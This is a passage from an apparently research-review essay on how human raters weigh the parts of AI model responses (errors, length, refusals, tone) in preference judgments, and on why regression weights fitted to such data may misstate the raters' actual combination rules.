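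### When the whole affects the parts

To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them two responses from the same model, one of which answered a different prompt. Raters gave the misplaced response the lower score more than 97% of the time. But they also marked misplaced responses more often for contradicting themselves and for factual errors, even though the instructions said that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality. Marks for repetition, refusal and formatting didn't get worse.

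Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decide a response is bad and then expect it to contain errors. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression changes how someone rates the separate parts. The factuality marks could also have a simpler explanation, since a summary of the wrong article can look false to someone who compares it with the right one. That explanation works less well for self-contradiction, which a rater can judge from the response alone.

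Halo effects are a problem for any study of how people combine the parts of a response, because the regression treats the attribute scores as causes of the overall judgment. If raters dislike a response's tone and therefore also give it a lower accuracy score, the regression will give accuracy some of the weight that belongs to tone.

A form that asks about specific qualities can also change the overall score. The crowdworkers who checked for errors gave their overall scores last, and in almost every case those scores correlated more strongly with the errors than the other group's did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for specific errors primes people to give them more weight. This seems plausible, but the error-checkers' overall scores came from the same people as the error marks. Anyone who wrongly thought they had found an error would have lowered their own score too, which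 would strengthen the correlation even without priming. Comparing both groups' scores with error marks from a third group would remove this problem. If priming is real, a form like Nvidia's partly creates the weights that researchers later find in its data.

### Errors in everyday use

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, studied choices that people made for their own purposes. They took 5,240 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two models and pick the better answer. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored every response on 29 properties, from friendliness to the number of severe errors. For each property, the pair got +1 if response A did better, −1 if response B did better, and 0 if they were equal. Li and colleagues then fitted this model separately for each kind of task:

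P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

Here φ₁ is the result for the first property, α₁ is its weight, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. If A does better on one property and the two responses are otherwise equal, the probability that A is preferred is σ(α) for that property. A probability of 50% means the property makes no difference. The table gives the averages for errors across all tasks, for the human users and for GPT-4-Turbo as a judge.

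| Response A has fewer | Chance that a user prefers A | Chance that GPT-4-Turbo prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |

The study defines a severe error as one that makes a response totally wrong, so 62.9% looks low. Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced models are. But the comparison favors GPT-4-Turbo, because it had also found the errors, and a judge will naturally react more to errors it can detect. Users may miss errors because they often ask questions they don't know the answer to. Having fewer severe errors was still among the three properties with the largest weights in eight of the eleven kinds of task. The false sentence about July in Response A would probably count as a minor or moderate error, so with these weights it would hardly hurt the response.

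The formula also assumes that strengths can make up for errors. The advantage in severe errors has a probability of 62.9%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.53. Two properties with probabilities of 57% have weights of about 0.28 each, so together they slightly outweigh it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the properties as independent and may miss interactions between them. If some users reject any response with a severe error, the model can only represent them by raising the weight of severe errors for everyone.

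One of their tests changed the responses instead of just observing them, by telling four models to display either the three properties that people liked most for the task or the three they liked least. Two of the paper's authors then compared the results with GPT-4-Turbo's standard answers on 80 prompts. The popular properties raised a model's win rate by at most 3.75 percentage points (three prompts), while the unpopular ones lowered it by between 2.5 and 20 points. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that raters give extra weight to bad parts, because one of the least popular properties was admitting limitations, and a model told to do this may not answer the question at all.

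### A negative weight for relevance

Jahan and colleagues fitted a similar model to 5,074 pairs from their dataset of long answers. They scored each answer on nine criteria with automatic tools, several of them based on language models, and used logistic regression to predict which answer people preferred from the differences in scores.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
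| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

Taken literally, the result would mean that people prefer less relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers may score well on relevance and still lose. I doubt that this fully explains the result, since the criteria probably overlap a great deal.

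An answer that directly addresses the question is likely to score well on coherence and completeness too. If coherence and relevance always rose together by one point, only the sum of their weights, 0.28, would affect the prediction, so weights of 0.14 each would predict just as well as 0.59 and −0.31. When criteria overlap, a regression can therefore predict choices correctly even if the way it splits the weight between them is almost arbitrary.

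As in the earlier studies, factuality may have a low weight because readers didn't notice the errors. About 70% of the sample comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where nobody asked voters to check anything and the "preferred" answer is one that got more votes than an earlier answer to the same question.

### How predictable are people's choices?

The nine criteria predicted 68.3% of choices in pairs that Jahan and colleagues had set aside for testing. GPT-4o, a much more complex model that read the answers directly, predicted 69.4%. Li and colleagues report 78.1% for human choices, but they appear to have measured this on the same data they used to fit the weights, which usually overstates accuracy.

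Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a larger project. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, has members of the public in the UK and US talk to two unnamed models. They compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics, then pick an overall winner. By June 2026, 23,707 people had cast 50,769 votes that picked a clear winner.

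Prolific tried to predict the winner from features of the conversations, including length, structure, flattery and AI-scored quality. Accuracy peaked at about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. An AI judge that read both conversations changed this by about a percentage point, even when it also had the rater's past reasoning. Prolific also had a model explain choices it had already seen, then turned the explanations into new features. When a model scored those features without knowing the winner, adding them made the predictions slightly worse.

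The unexplained third could reflect tastes that nobody has measured, or inconsistency in raters' choices. Prolific hasn't yet asked people to repeat their choices, but the repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that inconsistency could account for a large part of that third.

Prolific also found that a single factor accounts for 65% of the variation across the five ratings. It attributes this to a halo effect, which may be right, but some models really are better at several things at once, and that would produce the same pattern. The swapped prompts are stronger evidence of a halo effect because the text of the response stayed the same. Prolific also suggests that the 65% explains why predictions stop at 66%, but the two figures measure different things. Even if all five ratings reflected one overall impression, a good enough measure of the conversation could predict that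 impression most of the time.

In about 42% of votes, the winner was ahead on nearly every dimension. In 41% it was ahead on some dimensions and tied on the rest, and in 17% the person chose a model they considered worse on at least one dimension. Only these last voters clearly had to weigh a loss against a gain. When one response is at least as good on every dimension, adding, averaging and most other rules lead to the same choice.

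People also tended to repeat their own pattern, 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, so a single set of weights may not describe everyone. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two responses, and all seven found A warmer and B more direct. Six found A more persuasive, and the seventh saw no difference. Despite this near agreement, three preferred A overall and four preferred B. Response A broke off before the end, which may have bothered some of them more than others.

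Prolific reports that the leading models, with one exception, do reasonably well on every dimension without being the best at any. It concludes that uneven performance lowers a model's overall vote. Adding up the dimension scores can produce the same pattern without any penalty for unevenness. For example, a model that scores 8 on all four dimensions totals 32, while a model with one 10 and three 7s totals 31.

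### Weights for different tasks

The weights that Li and colleagues found depend heavily on what the user wanted.

| Task | Properties with the largest weights for human users |
|---|---|
| Advice | Rich information, length, good formatting |
| Conversation | Length, friendliness, fewer severe errors |
| Creative writing | Novelty, fewer severe errors, meeting the user's constraints |
| Code | Novelty, rich information, length |
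| Exam questions | Fewer severe errors, step-by-step solutions, authoritative tone |
| Explanations and factual questions | Fewer severe errors, length, relevance |

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, also found differences between tasks, using a simpler method that considers one attribute at a time. For example, if the preferred response is longer in 60 of 100 pairs, shorter in 30 and equally long in 10, length gets a score of (60 − 30) / 100, or 0.3. For summaries of Reddit posts, matching the original's intent and matching its formality scored highest. In two sets of answers to questions, answering the core question scored highest.

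These rankings run from the attributes people like to those they dislike. Invented and misleading information came in the lower half, where an attribute could have a strong negative effect, so its position isn't evidence that people ignore it. The method also doesn't hold other attributes constant. If longer answers contain more facts, a preference for facts will show up as a preference for length.

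People seem to give correctness more weight when the task is about getting something right, and they may also look harder for mistakes. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) studied the explanations that models give for their answers and found that correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of which explanation people preferred. This fits the table, where severe errors have the largest weight for exam questions.

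The studies agree most that refusals lower ratings. Refusals had the largest weight in the data from Hosking and colleagues, and admitting limitations was among the three least popular properties in nine of the eleven tasks in Li and colleagues' study. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) also found lower ratings for responses with more refusals or disclaimers, though general expressions of caution made almost no difference. Most of the studies also find that people reward substance, described as completeness, rich information or achieving the user's goal.

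Findings on length conflict. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for relevance and 1.93 for lists and headings. Hosking and colleagues found that people liked longer responses until repetition became a problem. But in Prolific's data, a response that was one standard deviation more verbose than its rival had 0.96 times the odds of winning. Prolific used AI to score such features, and its verbosity score may reflect padding more than word count. If so, the results could be consistent, because people could like long answers but dislike padded ones.

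An attribute's estimated weight can also reflect which models wrote the responses. In Prolific's data, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery multiplied the odds of winning by 1.33. After Prolific adjusted for each model's overall strength, the figure fell to 1.12, which raises an even chance of winning to about 53%. The same adjustment reduced the figure for achieving the user's goal from 1.49 to 1.28, which raises an even chance to about 56%. Studies without such an adjustment may overstate an attribute's effect when stronger models happen to show more of it.

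### An equal-weight sum

The best predictions come from *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a study of speech in which native Japanese speakers listened to a line in English and two Japanese versions of it. They chose the better version overall and could not call a tie. They then compared the versions on the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, and could call a tie on any of these. Three people judged most of the comparisons.

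Huo and colleagues scored each dimension by subtracting the votes for B from the votes for A and dividing by the number of listeners. Suppose all three listeners prefer A for emotion, two prefer A for timing, one prefers B for pronunciation, and they hear no other differences. The scores are 1, 2/3 and −1/3, with 0 for the other two dimensions. Their sum, 4/3, is positive, so the method predicts that most listeners chose A.

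This sum predicted the majority's choice in 93.0% of 302 comparisons, each time using a model fitted to other comparisons. A more flexible model, with separate weights for the dimensions and extra terms for ties, was right in 92.1%. The gap is only about three comparisons, so it isn't evidence that the dimensions matter equally. With so little data, errors in estimating the separate weights can easily cancel the benefit of having them.

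For Spanish versions, the equal-weight sum predicted the winner in 82.6% of 293 comparisons. All three listeners chose the same winner in about 48% of the Spanish comparisons, compared with 60% of the Japanese ones. A 2–1 majority is harder to predict because one changed vote would reverse it.

| Study | Who scored the parts | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Automatic measures, including AI scores | 66% |
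| Jahan and colleagues | Automatic tools | 68.3% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78.1% |
| Huo and colleagues, Spanish | The same listeners | 82.6% |
| Huo and colleagues, Japanese | The same listeners | 93.0% |

The speech results are probably so much better mainly because the same people judged the parts and the whole. If a listener misheard a word, the mistake could affect both judgments, but an automatic tool's scores wouldn't reflect it. The listeners also chose the winner first, so a halo effect could have pulled their later answers toward that choice. In a separate test set, the majority heard no difference on 55% of the dimension questions, so only two or three dimensions per comparison could conflict.

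Because the equal-weight sum fits well, someone who has listeners' votes on the five dimensions can usually predict the winner of a new Japanese comparison without estimating how much each dimension matters or how the dimensions interact. An average would work equally well, because the number of dimensions is always five. Huo and colleagues caution that the good fit doesn't establish that the sum causes the overall preference. A sum can also fit choices that people make in other ways.

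## When does a single flaw decide the judgment?

Raters who reject every answer in which they notice a false statement can still look tolerant of errors if they miss most false statements. Average ratings alone therefore can't show whether a single flaw decides the judgment.

Before a flaw can decide a judgment, the rater has to notice it, consider it serious, and conclude that the strengths of the response don't make up for it. Only the last step depends on the combination rule, but most of the evidence is about the first two.

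### Confident errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether confident wording hides errors. They told five language models to write in different styles, including a cautious, uncertain one and an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 responses. Because the style might change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers also checked 300 responses themselves for each type of error. The table leaves out responses that refused the request.

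| Style | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in assertive responses as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked errors less than a third as often in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, which gave the models fewer chances to be wrong. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so the difference in their counts could be due to chance. But even if the true error rates were equal, crowdworkers would have missed more errors in the assertive responses. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers marked.

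Responses rated as more assertive also tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). Hidden errors may explain part of this, but raters may also like a confident tone, or think a good answer sounds confident.

### Planted errors

Researchers can be more certain that an answer contains an error if they introduce it deliberately. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions correctly, then write versions with factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. GPT-4 wrote each version at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

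A group of 377 crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons between these answers, and another 20 people made 200. Wu and Aji call the 20 experts because they had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The table shows the results as Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short |
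|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |

The crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, while the experts did the reverse. The crowdworkers probably missed many of the errors, since they rated short answers with major errors almost as highly as short correct ones (955 against 963) when Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone. Bad grammar, which readers can see without checking facts, lowered their rating of long answers to 1015, slightly below their rating for long answers with major factual errors. The experts gave long answers with bad grammar 1108, far above the 892 they gave those with major factual errors.

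Language models can also miss planted errors. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models graded copies of an earthquake project, with a different error planted in each copy. Only one of the seven errors, made-up data, lowered the average mark substantially. Removing an adjustment that the accompanying paper still described lowered the average only from 95 to 90. One grader cut its mark from 92 to 77, while two didn't change theirs.

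### Reacting without marking

Annotators sometimes react to an error without marking it. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had bilingual speakers and translators mark the errors in translations and then score each passage from 0 to 100. As an attention check, they replaced part of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." The average score fell from 79.5 to 52.6, and the undamaged version got the higher score in 86% of cases. But annotators marked the random words only 56% of the time, so researchers who count only marked errors will underestimate how much raters noticed.

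Marks can also be wrong. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked 108 marks made by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test and found only 45.3% fully correct. For *JuICE* (2026), a dataset of cultural and linguistic errors, two native speakers and two language models looked for errors in each response, partly because people might miss some. An error went into the dataset only if all the people who checked it agreed.

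Showing responses side by side can help raters notice a mistake that appears in more than one, but it may also lead them to read less carefully. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators agreed more closely on scores when they saw three translations at once than when they saw one. However, they marked fewer errors per passage (1.5 compared with 1.9) and spent less time on each passage (54 seconds compared with 78).

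### The price of an error

Translation researchers have worked out detailed ways to score the severity of errors. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme, or MQM, annotators mark each error and label its severity, and a formula adds up the penalties. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used these penalties:

| Type of error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled to mark separate errors | 25 |
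| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

Annotators marked at most five errors in a passage, so the total ran from 0 to 25. The MQM formula penalizes errors but gives no credit for strengths such as an elegant phrase, so its totals can't show whether strengths make up for errors.

Freitag and colleagues tried penalties from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking of translation systems stable with telling the systems apart. The penalty therefore doesn't measure how bad a major error seems to people. In Kocmi and colleagues' study, annotators both marked errors and gave overall scores. The error totals matched those scores best when a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one.

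That is close to 5, but the annotators' training may have produced it. A tutorial they had to complete before starting told them to give 80% to a short sentence with a minor error and 20% to one with a major error, so the deductions, 20 and 80 points, already had a ratio of 1 to 4.

Researchers disagree more about critical errors, a category above major. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives them a penalty of 10, while *LQM* (2026) uses 25 and divides the total penalty by the number of words:

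Score = max(0, 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words))

With this formula, one critical error lowers a 20-word translation's score to 0, but a 100-word translation with the same error still scores 75. *MQM-APE* (2024) doesn't adjust for length. It sets the penalty for a critical error at 25 and caps the total penalty at 25, so one critical error gives a translation the lowest possible score, however good the rest is.

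### Penalties and overall impressions

Freitag and colleagues also had other professional translators give the same translations an overall score from 0 to 6. These scores ranked the translation systems in mostly the same order as the MQM totals. For individual passages, the rank correlation was only about 0.5, so the two methods ordered about three quarters of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. Different people did the two tasks, so some of the disagreement must come from differences between raters.

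Crowdworkers used the same 0 to 6 scale, but their averages for the ten sets of English-to-German translations ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. For Chinese-to-English translations, crowdworkers ranked a machine system first, while the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine. The crowdworkers may have missed errors, or noticed them but thought them unimportant.

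Experts, too, differ in how many errors they mark. Kocmi and colleagues hired professionals experienced with MQM, who marked 0.53 errors per passage. Annotators in an earlier MQM project had marked 3.37 per passage in the same translations. Both groups rated about a third of the errors they marked as major, so they differed much less on severity than on the number of errors.

Annotators' overall scores may also reflect things they didn't mark. In Kocmi and colleagues' study, the overall scores agreed better with the earlier MQM ratings than did penalty totals calculated from the same annotators' marks, though the difference was small in one of two runs. The annotators may have taken unmarked errors into account when scoring, as they did with the random words.

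### Does a second error cost less?

Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, asked quality managers at three institutions how many minor errors they would accept in texts of 1 to 20 pages, and told them not to calculate. The acceptable number rose with length, but less than proportionally. Gladkoff and colleagues interpret this partly to mean that each additional error has less impact.

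But if later errors mattered less, managers would accept more errors per page in long texts, and they said they accept fewer. Their answers imply that ten errors in ten pages are worse than one error in one page. A rater who averages over pages would treat the two alike, while a rater who counts errors and ignores length would accept the same number in any text. The managers seem to fall between these two. However, they were describing their standards, not rating actual translations.

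Actual scores also seem to depend on the number of errors, not just their density. In Kocmi and colleagues' data, the number of major errors correlated at −0.52 with the overall score, compared with −0.37 for the number divided by the length of the passage. This is some evidence against averaging, because a rater who averages should mind an error less in a long passage.

The best way to test whether a second error lowers a rating less than the first is to vary the number of errors while keeping the length constant, as Wu and Aji did. One minor error lowered the experts' rating of long answers by 25 points, and about two more lowered it by another 113. The crowdworkers' rating fell by 17 points and then by another 42. Neither result suggests that later errors matter less. Each expert rating comes from only about 33 comparisons, though, so these differences are imprecise.

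Even if later errors did lower ratings less on average, raters might not be treating them more leniently. Suppose raters have a 25% chance of noticing each error and reject any answer in which they notice one. They will reject 25% of answers with one error, 44% with two and 58% with three. Each error adds fewer rejections than the one before because some raters have already rejected the answer.

### Can strengths make up for it?

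The regressions showed that refusals lower ratings a great deal, but this is weak evidence that strengths can't make up for a flaw. A response that refuses the whole request has few strengths, so even a rater who adds up the parts would give it a low score. A clear, well-reasoned solution with the wrong final answer is a better test, as is an excellent answer that includes one dangerous instruction.

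In some evaluations, a single failure decides the judgment because the designers made that a rule. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), experts judged whether each of two responses was correct and which they preferred. If only one was correct, it won. The experts' preference counted only when both or neither were correct. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, compares grades based on penalty totals with a scheme that fails any translation with a critical error. Such rules show what the designers wanted, but not whether raters left to themselves would let a response's strengths compensate for a failure.

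Wu and Aji's study comes closer to a test because it combines errors with length, which raters usually like. The experts rated long answers with about three minor errors almost the same as short correct ones (1024 against 1029). Length therefore seems to have made up for minor errors, but it didn't make up for major ones. A weighted sum can explain both results if it gives major errors more weight.

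A strict rule can also explain the result for major errors, if raters sometimes miss them. Suppose raters reject any answer in which they notice a major error, and notice at least one with probability q. When they notice none, they choose between the long and short answers as if both were correct. If p is the long answer's expected score when both are correct, then a short correct answer has this expected score against a long one with major errors:

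q + (1 − q)(1 − p)

For the experts, p is 68% and the short correct answer's expected score is 69%, so q would have to be 54%. For the crowdworkers, p is 67% and the expected score is 42%, so q would have to be 13%. Experts and crowdworkers could therefore follow the same strict rule and differ only in how often they notice errors. They could also notice errors equally often and differ in how much they care about them, although the crowdworkers' accuracy ratings make that less likely.

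If a bad part reduces the influence of the good ones, length should help less when an answer contains serious errors. Among the experts, length added 133 points to correct answers but only 60 to those with major errors. This fits configural weighting, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be chance. Among the crowdworkers, length added 121 points to correct answers and 72 to 88 to answers with factual errors. There was no sign that it helped less as the errors got worse. Length is also a poor measure of quality, because the extra 50 words in a bad answer may contain more bad advice.

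None of these studies varies an answer's other strengths while keeping a serious flaw the same and making sure raters know about it. Developers could run such a test with Response A by writing a brief version and a richer one, each with and without the false sentence about July, and telling half of the raters which sentence is false. If informed raters subtract a fixed penalty, the error will lower their ratings of both versions equally. If they reject any answer with a false statement, they will give both flawed versions the same low rating. Comparing informed and uninformed raters would show how much of an apparent tolerance for errors comes from not noticing them.

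## Can the rule be recovered from rating data?

Most studies of what raters value in model answers fit a weighted sum to their judgments. A weighted sum can fit well even when raters don't combine the parts of an answer by adding them, so a good fit doesn't show that they do.

### How well a sum fits the minimum rule

Suppose a rater scores accuracy and clarity from 1 to 5 and always reports the lower of the two as the overall score. Suppose also that all 25 combinations of scores are equally likely.

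The overall score is then 1 for nine combinations, 2 for seven, 3 for five, 4 for three and 5 for one:

Mean = (9 × 1 + 7 × 2 + 5 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 5) / 25 = 2.2

Variance = (9 × 1² + 7 × 2² + 5 × 3² + 3 × 4² + 1 × 5²) / 25 − 2.2² = 6.2 − 4.84 = 1.36

The next step is to find how the overall score changes with accuracy. When accuracy is 1, the overall score is always 1. When accuracy is 2, 3, 4 or 5, the overall score averages 1.8, 2.4, 2.8 or 3, because a low score for clarity often holds it down. Each attribute has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, so:

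Covariance = (1 × 1 + 2 × 1.8 + 3 × 2.4 + 4 × 2.8 + 5 × 3) / 5 − 3 × 2.2 = 7.6 − 6.6 = 1

Slope = covariance / variance of accuracy = 1/2

Clarity has the same slope, and the regression gives:

Predicted overall score = ½ × accuracy + ½ × clarity − 0.8

Because the attributes are independent, the variance they explain adds up. Each attribute explains (½)² × 2 = ½, for a total of 1, so the regression explains 1 / 1.36 = 25/34, or about 74%, of the variance in the overall score.

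The lower of two scores is their average minus half the gap between them, and the regression replaces half the gap with its mean, 0.8. Its predictions are therefore 0.8 too low when the two scores are equal and 1.2 too high when one is 1 and the other is 5. Someone who saw only the regression result would probably conclude that accuracy and clarity matter equally and that each can make up for the other, when the rating is actually the lower of the two scores.

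A less extreme rater is even harder to detect. If the worse attribute has three times the weight of the better one, as in the range model with ω = −¼, the regression explains 92% of the variance.

Choices between responses don't help much in recovering the rule either. Suppose the rater who uses the minimum rule picks between two such responses. When the rater has a preference, the preferred response has the higher total 87% of the time, the lower total 4% of the time, and an equal total 9% of the time. Counting ties as half right, a plain sum predicts 91% of the choices, close to the 93% that an equal-weight sum achieved for listeners comparing Japanese speech.

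### Linear models of judges

Psychologists have long known that linear models imitate judges well. Henry Wallace suggested in 1923 that such models could show what corn judges had in mind. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that the approach has been extremely successful, citing among others a 1974 review he wrote with Bernard Corrigan. He calls these models "paramorphic", the psychologist Paul Hoffman's term for models that simulate a person's judgments without describing how the person reaches them.

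Dawes says linear models work well when a higher value on each attribute predicts a higher outcome, whatever the values of the others. The minimum rule nearly meets this condition, since raising an attribute never lowers the judgment. Most other rules a sensible rater might use also come close to meeting it.

Good predictions also don't show that the fitted weights are right. The negative weight that Jahan and colleagues found for relevance had this problem. One of Dawes's examples used three measures to predict professors' later ratings of 111 graduate students. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48 with those ratings, while regression weights gave only 0.38 on new data.

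The units of the attribute scores matter too. Dawes describes a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers used financial ratios to predict which firms would go bankrupt, and 77% of the officers did better than linear models of their own judgments. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, 72% of the models did better than the officers. Uneven use of rating scales causes a similar problem. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that researchers can't verify that an annotator perceives the steps on a scale as equal.

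Some researchers have directly fitted rules in which a strength in one part cannot make up for a weakness in another. In 1970 Einhorn approximated a cut-off rule with nonlinear functions and found that these functions fitted certain decisions better than a linear model. But *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) describes empirical support for nonlinear strategies as rare and linear models as a good approximation in many settings. A good approximation is weak evidence that people add the parts, because a sum can explain 74% of the variance even in judgments that follow the minimum rule.

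A better test is to include a term that would be unnecessary if raters simply added up the scores. Ganzach and Czaczkes compared four nonlinear models on 12 datasets, and the scatter model, which adds a term for the spread of the scores, fit best. When judges used fairly similar strategies, testing the scatter term was also more likely to detect a nonlinear rule than comparing the fit of whole models.

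With two attributes, the standard deviation of the scores is half the gap between them. When the regression in the example includes this standard deviation, its weight is −1 and the explained variance rises from 74% to 100%. Real data are much messier, partly because the attribute scores may depend on the overall judgment.

### When the verdict comes first

In a halo effect, a rater's overall judgment of a response shapes the scores they give its individual attributes. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and other qualities were suspiciously similar.

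In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed each of 118 students one of two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and friendly in one interview and cold and distant in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating.

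The students who saw the cold version also got the direction of influence wrong. They believed that their ratings of the instructor's accent and other attributes had led them to dislike him, and that disliking him hadn't affected those ratings. A researcher who regresses overall scores on attribute scores likewise assumes that the influence runs from the attributes to the overall judgment. Asking raters to explain their verdicts wouldn't correct this assumption, because they may be as mistaken as the students were.

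The halo effect also removes the most informative cases from the data. The rules differ most when a response is good in one way and bad in another, and the halo effect makes such responses look uniformly good or uniformly bad. Suppose a rater rejects a very clear response because it contains a false statement, then gives it a 2 for clarity instead of a 5. The response now looks poor on both attributes, so a sum, an average and a minimum all predict a low overall score. In the earlier example, if half of the responses had the same score on both attributes, the linear regression would explain 82% of the variance instead of 74%.

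A small study in *JudgeProfile* suggests that halo effects don't always dominate. Seven people judged 23 pairs of responses, 21 of which the researchers chose because AI judges had disagreed about them. For each pair, the raters first picked the better response and then compared both responses on two or three attributes. Any two raters agreed on the better response 62.1% of the time, but on the attribute comparisons 92.3% of the time.

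*JudgeProfile* warns that the question order may have anchored raters' answers about attributes to their overall choice. Anchoring should have made raters with opposite preferences disagree about the attributes too, yet they agreed about them 89.9% of the time, compared with 92.2% for raters who preferred the same response. Anchoring is therefore an unlikely explanation for the high agreement. But the sample is tiny, and the researchers chose pairs whose differences were easy to inspect.

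Judges also disagree more about some attributes than others. When two AI judges in *JudgeProfile* preferred different responses, they agreed 96% of the time on which was more verbose but only 64% of the time on which was more factually accurate. Judges who disagree about accuracy can reach different verdicts even if they use the same combination rule.

### When raters have different rules

Most analyses pool the ratings of many people, and the average of several strict rules can look like a lenient one. Suppose one rater gives a 1 to any response with a false statement, and another gives a 1 to any rude response. Otherwise, both give a plain response a 3 and a rich one a 5. A polite response with a false statement then averages 2 if it is plain and 3 if it is rich, so richness appears to partly make up for the false statement, even though the first rater gives both responses a 1.

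| Response | Rater who rejects false statements | Rater who rejects rudeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no flaw | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rich, no flaw | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain, polite, one false statement | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rich, polite, one false statement | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The first rater thinks the false statement ruins the rich response, and the second doesn't mind it at all. On average, they score that response as highly as the plain one without a false statement. Rich content therefore seems to make up for the error, although neither rater judges the responses that way.

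The average rating still slightly reflects the strict rules, because rich content adds 2 points to a sound response and only 1 to a flawed one. With ten raters who each reject a different flaw, rich content adds 2 points to a sound response and 1.8 to a response with one flaw, which few studies could distinguish from the result of an additive rule.

The AI judges in *JudgeProfile* differ consistently in the weights they give to attributes. *JudgeProfile* estimated these weights with a linear model. Each judge's weights were very similar when fitted separately on two halves of the data, but the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. The model correctly predicted about 82% of the judges' verdicts, though *JudgeProfile* notes that this doesn't imply that the judges combine attributes linearly.

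Raters also use scales differently, which affects whose rule the pooled data reflect. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of one annotator who scores between 0 and 10 on a 100-point scale and another who scores between 90 and 100. Researchers can correct for this difference in level by subtracting each annotator's mean, but that doesn't remove differences in spread. An annotator who uses the whole scale still affects the pooled weights far more than one who stays within ten points.

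### Noise

Analyzing each rater separately would solve the pooling problem, but individual ratings are noisy. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people rated pairs of chatbot responses to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Some read the responses and others heard them in a computer voice.

| | Reliability of one rater (95% confidence interval) | Reliability of the average of about nine raters |
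|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.24 (0.17 to 0.30) | 0.74 |
| Audio | 0.31 (0.23 to 0.38) | 0.81 |

A reliability of 0.24 means about a quarter of the variation in individual ratings comes from raters agreeing that some responses are better than others. The rest comes from differences between raters and inconsistency within each rater. The difference between text and audio could easily be due to chance.

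At this level of noise, even the correct rule can't explain individual ratings well. Suppose every rater uses the minimum rule from the earlier example and the reliability is 0.24. The minimum rule then explains 24% of the variance in individual ratings and the linear regression explains 18%, so the gap between them shrinks from 26 percentage points to about six. Averaging the ratings of nine raters raises these figures to 74% and 54%, which widens the gap to 20 points. But if raters use different rules, averaging mixes those rules.

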